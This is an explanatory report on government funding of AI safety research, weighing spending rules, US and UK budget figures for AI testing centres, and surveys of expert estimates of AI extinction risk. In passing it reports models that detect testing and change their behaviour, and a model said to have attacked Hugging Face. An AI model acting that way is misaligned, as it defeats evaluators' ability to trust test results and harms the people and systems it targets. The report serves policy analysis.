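# Government spending on AI safety research: long-run risk and present-day obligations

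## What is being asked, and the terms needed to answer it

AI safety research is meant to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. AI companies and governments each fund part of it. The question is whether governments, especially the US government, should fund it on a scale that matches the long-run danger from AI, and what that would mean for their duties to people in need today.

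Published answers differ widely. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses an economic model to argue that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year makes sense under most of the assumptions he tried. Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school, puts that at more than 310 billion dollars a year. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, a cost-benefit study by Shulman and Thornley, allots up to 10 billion dollars to AI safety and governance over a decade. Over ten years the two figures differ by a factor of about three hundred, although both works put similar values on a human life. The main federal centre for testing AI models received about 10 million dollars in fiscal 2026.

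Part of the gap arises because Jones looks for the best level of spending, while the 10 billion is a rough guess at what a list of useful measures would cost. But people also mean different things by spending "in proportion to the risk", and they often don't say whose deaths or lives they are counting.

### What counts as AI safety research

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries worked on *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which limits the field to technical work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". It sorts that work into four areas:

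- Risk assessment measures what a system can do and how much harm might follow, for example through trials of how far a model helps a would-be attacker build a biological weapon.
- Development covers methods that engineers apply before release, such as filtering weapons-related material out of the training data.
- Control means monitoring a running system and stepping in when it misbehaves.
- Societal resilience is preparation outside the AI companies, such as faster repair of vulnerable software.

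Two terms apply throughout this list. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. Interpretability is the study of how a model works internally, which even its builders understand poorly. These problems already exist. Some models, for example, can recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour, which makes the results hard to trust.

Regulation is distinct from research. Inventing a test for dangerous capabilities is research, while a law that obliges developers to report the results is regulation. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023, published in *Science* in May 2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues treat research problems separately from measures such as licensing, compulsory reporting and legal liability. They also point out that good regulation depends on research, since a regulator cannot enforce a limit on dangerous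 capabilities that nobody knows how to measure. Companies bear most of the cost of rules, while research grants come from the treasury.

Research that merely uses AI does not count as safety research either. Doubling government spending on AI-assisted drug discovery, for example, may do a great deal of good without adding to it. Safety research is harder to distinguish from research that makes AI more capable. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that outsiders struggle to tell the two apart, and that honest safety work can itself make a system more capable. Any budget figure for "safety" therefore depends on how someone has labelled the research.

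### Why private money may fall short

The main economic case for public funding is that much safety research is a public good, meaning that everyone benefits from it whether or not they paid. Suppose one company spends 50 million dollars on a reliable way to detect deception in AI models and publishes it. Its rivals can use the method for free, and the public is safer whichever company's models it uses. The company gets back only a small part of that value, so it has reason to spend less than the method is worth to everybody. The Singapore Consensus argues that rivals can share much safety research without losing much competitive advantage, as Boeing and Airbus share information on aviation safety. That helps cooperation, but it also means that the research gives whoever pays for it little advantage in the market.

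Developers also do not bear all the losses from a disaster, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Victims bear the rest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) builds this into a model of competing AI firms, in which a disaster permanently ends the firms' profits and the firms weigh no other harm. According to the paper, a safe pace of development would be easier to sustain if firms took some of society's losses into account.

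Insurance covers only part of the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) puts the most that commercial insurers can cover at 20 billion dollars. US agencies assign about 10 million dollars to one expected death, so an accident that killed 2,000 people would reach that limit. The state becomes the insurer of last resort for losses above it, because no government can credibly promise to withhold relief after a major disaster. Taxpayers therefore already carry that risk, whether or not anyone has budgeted for it.

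Markets reward some safety work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. A chatbot that gives customers bad legal advice damages the agency's reputation, so the agencies have reason to pay for safer behaviour. In Tsoy's model, competition generally pushes them to invest more than would be best for the industry's profits. The supplier may invest too little, because it does not collect the full value of its safety work. Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The case for public money is therefore weakest for everyday product failures and strongest for research that addresses rare disasters and produces results everyone can use.

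Even there, a shortfall in private spending does not prove that the government should cover it. Governments could make developers liable for harm or require them to carry insurance. They could also make the industry pay for safety research, and Jones raises the possibility of doing so through a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American nuclear operators set up their own body to inspect plants and conduct research. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation, though it had the backing of federal regulators.

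The same difficulty arises between countries. An AI system built in one country can do harm in another, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists such cross-border effects among the problems that are harder for countries to handle without coordination. A US government that counts only American lives will spend less than the world as a whole would want. Shulman and Thornley give the example of a trillion-dollar measure that, on their cautious assumptions, would be too expensive for the United States alone but worth buying for a group of nations that shared the cost.

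### Three meanings of "in proportion to the risk"

One meaning, the expected-loss rule, sets spending in proportion to expected loss, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the number of deaths it would cause. If risk A has ten times the expected loss of risk B, it gets ten times the money.

Economists usually have a different rule in mind, which is that a government should keep spending on a risk until the last dollar saves no more than it would elsewhere. This rule depends on the marginal return, meaning what the next dollar achieves, so a huge risk that money cannot reduce should get no funding. In Jones's model, which uses this rule, the best level of spending is large under most assumptions but zero where the risk is small enough and spending is ineffective enough.

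An invented example shows how far these two rules can diverge. A government has 110 million dollars to divide between risk A, which causes 10,000 expected deaths a year, and risk B, which causes 1,000. Every 10 million dollars spent on A prevents 2 expected deaths. Every 10 million spent on B prevents 20 for the first 50 million, but then the good projects run out and each further 10 million prevents only 1.

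| Rule | Spent on A | Spent on B | Expected deaths prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | $100 million | $10 million | 40 |
| Marginal return | $60 million | $50 million | 112 |

Under the marginal rule, the smaller risk gets five times as much money as under the expected-loss rule, and the government prevents nearly three times as many deaths. If the government could also fund a vaccination programme that prevents 3 deaths for every $10 million, the marginal rule would move all of A's $60 million to vaccines, even though A would still be by far the larger danger.

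Under the marginal rule, the size of a risk matters because it affects the return on each dollar. If 10 million dollars removed the same percentage of either risk, money spent on A would save ten times as many lives as money spent on B. In the example, the first block removes 2 percent of B but only 0.02 percent of A. That hundredfold difference outweighs the tenfold difference in size, so the block saves more lives when spent on B. Anyone who argues for a large budget from the size of the AI risk alone is assuming that research can remove a decent fraction of that risk.

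The remaining meaning is a fixed share of AI research budgets. Bengio and colleagues want large technology firms and public funding bodies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on the problems the paper lists, and on safety and ethical use more generally. Those problems include oversight, robustness, interpretability and tests for dangerous capabilities, but also reducing bias, so the money would pay for more than preventing catastrophes. They describe the sum as comparable to what the same funders spend on making AI more capable, and contrast it with an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications concern safety.

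A share is practical because it can be set without agreement on the probability of disaster, and it grows with the research it is meant to balance. But it depends on the funder's own budget rather than on the danger. Under a one-third share, a government with an AI research budget of 3 billion dollars would owe safety 1 billion. If it halved that budget, it would owe 500 million, even though private companies might still be building the same systems. The amount also depends on what the share is a percentage of. OpenAI's 2023 pledge to alignment, which Gan cites, was 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then, so later purchases did not increase it. And since outsiders can hardly tell safety work from capability work, a funder could meet part of any quota by relabelling capability work as safety work.

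### Putting a value on small risks

Cost-benefit analysis starts from willingness to pay, the most that people would give up for a stated reduction in risk. Analysts ask people directly or infer it from their behavior, such as how much extra pay workers demand for dangerous jobs. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay 1,000 dollars to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one expected death, which is the value of a statistical life, or VSL. The VSL is a price for small risks spread over many people, and does not measure what a named person is worth or would pay to escape certain death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021, which Shulman and Thornley quote, was 11.8 million dollars, with a range from about 7 million to 16.5 million.

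Jones applies the same arithmetic to a larger danger. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars a person. That is more than annual US GDP per person, which he puts at about 85,000 dollars. He explains that the first figure covers all the years a person has left, while the second covers a single year. But analysts usually derive the VSL from risks a hundred times smaller than 1 percent, and willingness to pay need not rise in proportion to the risk.

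Discounting gives less weight to costs and benefits that arrive later, partly because people prefer benefits sooner and partly because money spent today could have earned a return elsewhere. At a yearly rate *r*, a benefit *B* that arrives in *t* years counts today as *B*/(1 + *r*)^*t*. Shulman and Thornley, relying on a 2008 source, give 3 and 7 percent as the rates that the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use. A benefit of 100 dollars ten years away counts as 74 dollars at 3 percent and 51 dollars at 7 percent. If it is a century away, it counts as about 5 dollars at 3 percent and 12 cents at 7 percent. The choice of rate therefore matters somewhat for a disaster that might happen within ten years, but far more for the distant future.

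The opportunity cost of spending money is the best alternative use given up. A programme can pass a cost-benefit test and still be worse than that alternative. In the example, research on risk A costs 5 million dollars for each death prevented, which is below the VSL of 10 million, but the vaccination programme costs only about 3.3 million. A benefit-cost ratio, the value of a programme's benefits divided by its cost, can also mislead when it covers a whole package, because the average may be good even if the last dollar spent achieves very little.

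### How a US budget gets made

The president begins the budget process with a request, which the Office of Management and Budget assembles from the agencies' bids. The request has no legal force. One of the larger items in Shulman and Thornley's costing, 88.2 billion dollars over five years, comes from the Biden administration's 2023 budget request, and may differ greatly from what Congress approved.

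Congress then acts through two kinds of law. An authorization permits a programme to exist and may cap its funding, but usually provides no money. An appropriation supplies the money. Congress can authorize a large AI testing programme and appropriate almost nothing for it, so the announcement of an authorization is weak evidence of how much money the programme will receive.

Discretionary spending is the part of the federal budget that Congress sets through yearly appropriations, and it funds defence, science agencies and much else. Mandatory spending, which makes up more than half of the federal total, is set by standing law. Social Security and Medicare, for example, pay whoever qualifies without a yearly vote on the total. Grants for AI safety research normally come from discretionary spending, so a few million dollars more for AI testing would compete first with other programmes in the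 same spending bill, such as weather forecasting or basic science. A programme costing 1 percent of GDP would be several times larger than that entire bill, and Congress would have to fund it through higher taxes, more borrowing or cuts across much of the government.

### People alive now and people not yet born

A catastrophe could harm both people alive today, who could be killed, and people who do not yet exist, who might never live or might live in a ruined world. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and an existential catastrophe as one that destroys humanity's long-term potential. A global catastrophe need not be an existential one. For example, an event could kill 5 billion people, most of those alive at the time, but leave humanity's long-term potential largely intact if the survivors' descendants rebuilt civilisation over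 several thousand years.

Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, gives great weight to people not yet born. Shulman and Thornley think democratic governments cannot base policy on its strong form, because it would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in the risk of extinction. They instead base their case for more spending on the deaths it could prevent among people alive now. Jones's baseline also gives future generations no weight, but he adds a separate term for readers who want to include them.

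The conflict with present needs differs according to whether the argument for AI safety research is based on the interests of living people or of the unborn. If it is based on living people, the research and a vaccination programme are rival ways of saving members of the same generation, and a government can compare them by deaths prevented per dollar. The result depends on how likely a disaster is within those people's lifetimes and how much research can reduce that likelihood. If the argument is based on the unborn, even a very small cut in the risk of extinction may outweigh everything else a government does, but someone who doubts that we owe possible people their existence will reject that conclusion however good the research is.

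## What governments now spend on AI safety research

The clearest public record of US spending on AI safety covers one small office, the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI models. The office is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. It was first called the AI Safety Institute, then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The budget documents for fiscal 2026 and 2027 call it CAISI.

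CAISI received $10 million in each of the fiscal years 2024 through 2026 (October 2023 to September 2026), according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Because pay and prices rose, that money bought a little less each year.

### What Congress provided for fiscal 2026

President Trump signed the law that funds NIST on 23 January 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year. The act provided 82.6 billion dollars for the Commerce and Justice departments and the science agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. CAISI's share was about 10 million dollars, or one dollar in every 8,300.

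House and Senate negotiators set NIST's AI funding in a joint explanatory statement, which tells agencies how to divide the money in the fiscal 2026 act. According to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*, the statement provides "no less than" 55 million dollars for NIST's AI work as a whole and "up to" 10 million for CAISI, its testing centre.

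The remaining 45 million or so pays for NIST's other AI work, such as guidelines, benchmarks and standards for the performance, reliability and security of AI systems. Some of this is safety research in the sense used here. That would include a method for checking whether a system resists attack, but not a standard way of measuring its speed.

NIST's total budget is a poor guide to its spending on AI safety research. The total rose from $1.16 billion in fiscal 2025 to $1.85 billion in fiscal 2026, which MacKenzie, in *House passes approps bill boosting funding for NIST, NAIRR, BIS*, called a major increase. But *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a set of slides from the agency, shows that $663 million of the 2026 total was congressionally directed spending, which Congress earmarks for particular projects. Without it, NIST's budget grew by only $27 million, and funding for its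 laboratories fell from $857 million to $844 million. Within the laboratory budget, the AI line rose from $51 million to $56 million.

An appropriation also differs from what an agency spends in a given year. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* also lists obligations, the sums an agency has legally committed to salaries, contracts and grants. In fiscal 2025 NIST was appropriated 51 million dollars for AI and committed 38 million. For 2026 it expected to commit 70 million against an appropriation of 56 million, and the difference would come from money left over from earlier years. Comparing obligations alone would suggest that NIST's AI work nearly doubled in a year when its appropriation rose by a tenth.

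### Ten million or eleven?

NIST's own documents use a base of $11 million for CAISI rather than $10 million, and they differ on the size of the 2027 request. In its budget submission, NIST requests a $16 million increase, to $27 million. In their slides, Gates and Szakal list a $17 million increase, to $28 million.

NIST's whole AI line would rise from 56 million to 73 million dollars. The submission attributes 16.05 million of the 17 million dollar increase to the expansion of CAISI and 0.95 million to higher pay and prices across the AI line. The slides count the full 17 million, including the inflation adjustment, as CAISI's.

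The gap between $10 million and $11 million is harder to explain, since NIST gives no reason for it beside either figure. The agency may have added $1 million. Its AI line is also $1 million above the minimum Congress set, at $56 million rather than $55 million, and an extra $1 million for CAISI would explain both gaps. But that fits badly with the words "up to" in the joint statement.

Alternatively, the 11 million may already include the inflation adjustment, in which case the slides count it twice. Ten million plus 0.95 million plus 16.05 million is exactly 27 million, the total in the submission. But NIST would have had to assign the whole adjustment to CAISI, which accounts for less than a fifth of the AI line. Neither explanation is certain. Congress allowed 10 million, NIST starts from 11 million, and the request comes to 27 or 28 million.

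### What the White House asked for

The only programme increase in NIST's 2027 request was for CAISI. The request would cut the agency's total funding to 854 million dollars by dropping the earmarks and reducing other research.

NIST would spend 11 million of the additional 16 million on rapid testing of American and foreign AI systems, to establish what they can do, where they are vulnerable and whether they threaten national security. The other 5 million would pay for research and published evaluations, "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values". The submission describes the increase as a way to speed up AI innovation and strengthen American dominance over foreign competitors. Testing whether a model helps someone build a chemical weapon is safety research whatever the motive, but assessing how far Chinese developers have progressed may have little to do with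 safety.

Most of the increase would pay for work by the government or its contractors. About $5.1 million is for pay and benefits for new staff, $3 million is for research and development contracts, and only $0.8 million is for grants. The request is mainly for what the Singapore Consensus calls risk assessment. A university group studying alignment or interpretability would get little of the money. NIST expects to publish eight reports on tests of leading AI models in 2027 with the increase, compared with four without it.

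### The bill for 20 million and the amendment for 100 million

While the request was before Congress, so was H.R. 9363, a separate bill that would write CAISI into law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican representative from California, sponsored it, and the House Science Committee approved it unanimously in June 2026. The committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation* describes a centre at NIST that would evaluate risks to national and economic security and work with companies voluntarily.

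The bill would authorize 20 million dollars a year for fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That is 120 million over six years. The yearly amount is twice the current budget but less than the 27 million that the White House had already requested for 2027. Because the bill only authorizes spending, Congress could still appropriate only 10 million.

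Obernolte thinks $20 million is too little. In committee he offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year, to reflect the extra work lawmakers expect from CAISI. He withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

Obernolte returned to the subject at a hearing in July, the same week OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told him that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", particularly to recruit experts who could earn more in industry. Kratsios gave no figure in the exchange that FedScoop reported. Obernolte again said CAISI needs close to 100 million a year.

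The 100 million figure is a legislator's estimate, and he says it does not come from a detailed costing. It is of little use for judging how much safety the money would buy. It is more useful as evidence about politics, because senior members of both parties were willing to consider ten times the current budget.

### Where fiscal 2027 funding stands

In early December 2026, two months into fiscal 2027, CAISI had no full-year budget. The House and Senate had each drafted a spending bill that covered NIST, but neither had become law.

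The House Appropriations Committee approved its bill on 13 May on a party-line vote. *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027* (Smith, 2026) noted on 13 November that the full House had still not passed it. The committee's bill would give NIST 1.3 billion dollars, including 275 million for earmarked projects. NIST's laboratories would get 725 million, which is 119 million less than in 2026 and slightly less than the White House requested. If CAISI received its full increase within this total, other laboratory programmes would have to shrink about as much as the White House proposed.

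The Senate Appropriations Committee released its draft bill on 12 November. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, the committee's summary of the bill, lists 1.1 billion dollars for NIST. The summary does not separate earmarks from the rest, so the sum is hard to compare with the House figure. The committee had not announced a date to vote on the draft when it was released.

The Senate summary gives no separate figure for CAISI, and NIST's table of the House figures covers only the agency's main accounts. If Congress does as it did for fiscal 2026, it will set CAISI's share in a joint statement, which the two chambers can write only after they agree on a final bill. For now, the higher sums appear only in a request, an authorization that has cleared one committee, and an amendment that its sponsor withdrew.

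In the meantime the government is operating under a continuing resolution, a temporary law that lets agencies keep running, usually at the previous year's funding level. Trump signed the current one on 2 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*, and it runs to 11 December. *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Akin, describes the resolution's funding as largely at fiscal 2026 levels. By the end of November the House had passed three of the twelve yearly spending bills and the Senate had passed none.

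At a rate of 10 million dollars a year, CAISI receives about 2 million for the 72 days from 1 October to 11 December. It would have received 5.3 million at the requested 27 million a year.

That delay will probably grow. *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (Trapnell, 2026) quotes Mike Rounds, a senator on the Appropriations Committee, who expected another continuing resolution until February or March. The White House asked for one until 31 March. By that date, halfway through the fiscal year, CAISI would have received about 5 million dollars instead of 13.5 million.

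Congress can make exceptions in a continuing resolution for programmes that cannot wait. Akin's *Stuffed Agenda, Unfinished Approps* (2026) describes the White House's list, which includes 2 billion dollars more for NASA's Artemis moon programme and 5 billion for the Golden Dome missile defence project. None of the exceptions Akin describes is for CAISI. A long extension would also leave the final decision to the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers from January.

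### Safety research without a budget line of its own

CAISI's funding is easy to count because Congress sets aside a specific sum for it. Other federal agencies also pay for research that could make AI systems safer, but usually from much larger budgets.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds most of its research through grants to universities, is the most important example. The Senate draft would give it 8.8 billion dollars, and the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* expresses general support for AI research at NSF and NIST. The amount that would go to safety can't be determined from either the total or the statement of support. Someone would have to go through the individual grants and decide which ones qualify. Readers might disagree, for example, about whether a project on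 why image-recognition systems fail in fog is safety research or ordinary engineering.

The same difficulty arises with DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, which is funded from a larger budget. The Senate's draft defence bill totals 1.07 trillion dollars. Military research on AI that withstands deliberate deception could help civilian developers, but its main purpose may be to make a weapon work under attack. Whether to include it in the total depends on whether research is classified by its purpose or by its possible uses.

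Spending on shared equipment is also hard to classify. The fiscal 2026 legislation included 30 million dollars, three times CAISI's budget, for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to computing power and data. They could use it to study how models deceive their users or to make a model faster, and the appropriation does not separate the two uses.

The same money can also be counted twice. CAISI's 10 million is part of NIST's 55 million, which is part of NIST's 1.85 billion. The centre appears under several names, and H.R. 9363 would introduce another, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, also abbreviated CAISI. Adding the bill's 20 million to CAISI's appropriation would overstate the centre's funding.

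A reasonable estimate of NIST's spending on AI safety research is between $10 million, which covers only CAISI, and $56 million, which covers all of NIST's AI work. The lower figure is probably too low because it leaves out security and reliability work elsewhere in the agency, and the higher one is probably too high because it includes standards for ordinary performance. It is not possible to calculate a total for the whole federal government from published budget lines.

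### The comparison with Britain

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) does similar work to CAISI. Published comparisons put its budget at almost six times or about eight times CAISI's, which would be roughly $60 million to $80 million a year. Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void* also describes the American budget as much lower, but Head Topics is a news aggregator and weak evidence for a precise ratio.

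Such a ratio depends partly on how the comparison is made. Using NIST's figure of 11 million for CAISI's budget instead of 10 million lowers the ratio from eight to about seven. Exchange rates also affect it, as does whether computing power counts as part of the budget or comes free from another department.

Each country also funds AI safety research outside its institute. Britain pays for the Alignment Project and for Safeguarded AI, a programme of its research agency ARIA, while the United States funds research through NSF and DARPA grants. A comparison of national spending would have to include all of these. Britain has chosen to build a larger testing institute, but the ratio of six or eight may not hold for AI safety research overall. Relative to national income, the gap between the two institutes is even larger, because Britain has the smaller economy.

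### How the sums compare

The table lists the main US figures. Only the rows marked "appropriated" are money that Congress has provided for a full year.

| Fiscal year | Body | Sum | Purpose and status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2026 | CAISI | $10 million a year | Testing AI models; appropriated | FedScoop |
| 2025 | NIST, all AI work | $51 million | Research, testing and standards; appropriated | NIST |
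| 2026 | NIST, all AI work | $56 million | The same, including CAISI; appropriated | NIST |
| 2026 | National AI Research Resource | $30 million | Computing and data for AI research of any kind; appropriated | MacKenzie |
| 2027 | CAISI | $27 million or $28 million | Expanded testing; requested by the White House | NIST; Gates and Szakal |
| 2027 to 2032 | CAISI | $20 million a year | Authorization in H.R. 9363; approved in committee | Roll Call |
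| Yearly | CAISI | $100 million | Amendment to H.R. 9363; withdrawn | FedScoop |
| 2027 | NIST, total | $1.3 billion | House committee bill | Gates and Szakal |
| 2027 | NIST, total | $1.1 billion | Senate committee draft | Senate Appropriations Committee |

Even the larger proposals for CAISI are modest compared with other items in the same spending bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice* (2026), requires at least 16.4 million dollars for enforcing trade duties, chiefly against underpriced and subsidised Chinese goods, which is more than CAISI's whole budget. Raising that budget from 10 million to 100 million dollars would take about 0.1 percent of the 81.1 billion in the draft.

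Spending falls much further short of the published recommendations. Jones's model supports spending 1 percent of GDP under most assumptions. CAISI's budget is about 1/31,000 of that amount, and Obernolte's $100 million would be about 1/3,100. Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion over a decade averages $1 billion a year, a hundred times CAISI's budget and about eighteen times NIST's entire AI budget line.

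Filling in the missing federal total could change how far US spending appears to be from Shulman and Thornley's smaller figure, but no plausible recount of existing grants could bring it near the level that Jones's model supports. Suppose, purely for illustration, that NSF, DARPA and other agencies together spend 500 million dollars a year on research that deserves to be called AI safety. With NIST's AI work, federal spending would then be about 556 million dollars. That is more than half the yearly average of Shulman and Thornley's allotment, which also covers governance, but less than 0.002 percent of GDP.

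## How large experts and forecasters think the risk is

AI has never caused a global catastrophe, so estimates of the risk rely on people's judgment rather than on counts of past cases. In large surveys, the typical AI researcher puts the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad at 5 or 10 percent. Forecasters with a good record on short-term questions have given lower figures, and some well-known safety researchers give far higher ones.

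### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. In October 2023 it wrote to everyone it could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,778 responses, a 15 percent response rate. Each respondent got one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

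| Possible event | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause this outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. About 10 percent of those invited replied. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, gives the main results. On the first question, the median rose to 10 percent and the mean to 18.3 percent. Across all three versions, 51 percent of respondents gave at least 10 percent, and 26 percent gave at least 25 percent.

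The median estimate doubled, but opinion probably moved much less. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median directly from 5 to 10 percent. In 2023, 41 to 51 percent of respondents, depending on the question, already gave an estimate of 10 percent or more.

The difference between median and mean matters more for spending. The median gives the typical researcher's answer and isn't affected by how high the highest answers are. A government that gave every respondent's judgement equal weight would calculate expected deaths from the mean, which for the hundred-year question was nearly three times the median.

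### Forecasters and standing panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on humanity's long-term dangers from June to October 2022, with 169 participants. Some were specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The others were superforecasters, most of whom had ranked in the top 2 percent for accuracy in a US intelligence agency's forecasting competition (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The organisers let the two groups debate and offered prizes, hoping they would converge, but they mostly did not, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*.

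In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, experts put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 20 percent and the chance of extinction at 6 percent, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Superforecasters gave 9 percent and 1 percent. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites a figure near 3 percent from the tournament for extinction from AI alone. This is presumably the experts' figure, since it exceeds the superforecasters' 1 percent for extinction from all causes.

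*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found them about equally accurate overall, so these results do not show which group to believe.

The institute also had AI sceptics debate people who were worried about AI, and reported the outcome in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*. The two groups' estimates of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 began roughly 20 percentage points apart, and the debate hardly changed either. But the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Part of the dispute therefore seems to be about timing, although the thousand-year question also covered outcomes milder than extinction.

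The institute's newest figures come from a standing panel that it surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10 percent of the people alive at the start. If AI progress to 2030 is slow and AI remains a capable assistant, the median expert gives an AI-caused catastrophe a 0.08 percent chance by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work, the chances are 1, 5 and 10 percent for the same years.

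The panel gave no overall figure, and calculating one from the two scenarios would require knowing how likely each scenario is. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier post about the panel, reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23 percent chance. The institute later corrected this because the experts had answered a different question.

Superforecasters were more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters. Their median probability for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage by 2050 was 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for the experts. The earlier disagreement, in which superforecasters were more optimistic, was about disasters on the scale of humanity as a whole.

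### How much weight the numbers can carry

These estimates are for different events. AI could disempower humanity without killing most people, and AI Impacts does not know how much of its respondents' 5 or 10 percent is for extinction. The 2026 panel's threshold is the death of a tenth of humanity, about 830 million people at today's population, while Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as 5 billion deaths. For any one forecaster, the chance that AI quickly kills 5 billion people should lie between the chance of extinction and the chance of losing a tenth of humanity.

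A Delphi study from MIT used a much lower threshold. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see each other's reasoning in between. According to IDM, the 272 participants judged 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant more than one million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A wave of cyberattacks could qualify without killing anyone, so these percentages are weak evidence about the risk of extinction.

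Wording affects the answers even when the event stays the same. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a median of 10 percent to extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI, but only 5 percent to extinction or disempowerment from AI in general. The first cannot be more likely than the second, which includes it. The 2022 survey had the same inconsistency. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so differences between the respondents are unlikely to explain it.

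Grace and colleagues describe another experiment, in which college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI almost a million times lower when the question included examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that, to her knowledge, researchers have seen this effect only once. She adds that someone who means 0.0001 percent would more naturally enter 0 or 1 than 5. That is a good reason to think respondents really believe the risk is several percent, though they could still be wrong.

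Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median of about 50 percent on a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. People who attend an event on AI risk are likely to be worried already. AI Impacts tries to avoid this problem by not mentioning risk in its invitations. Its respondents who had thought little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 percent, so people who were already worried do not explain the result. The 2024 sample probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues that AI Impacts draws on.

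A researcher can put the chance of disaster at 10 percent and still worry more about other things. Portfolio mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 percent named existential risk as their main concern.

The hardest problem to fix is that these forecasts have no track record. A weather forecaster who gives a 10 percent chance of rain on a hundred occasions should see rain about ten times, and can adjust if it rains thirty times. Nobody can test forecasts of human extinction that way. More sources do not help if they repeat each other. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models and warns that their answers probably echo published expert surveys.

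### Reasons behind high and low estimates

Individual estimates range from effectively zero to 99 percent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, at the low end and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at the high end. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote on X that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at more than 10 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, told the BBC that a 10 percent chance did not seem unreasonable to him, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*

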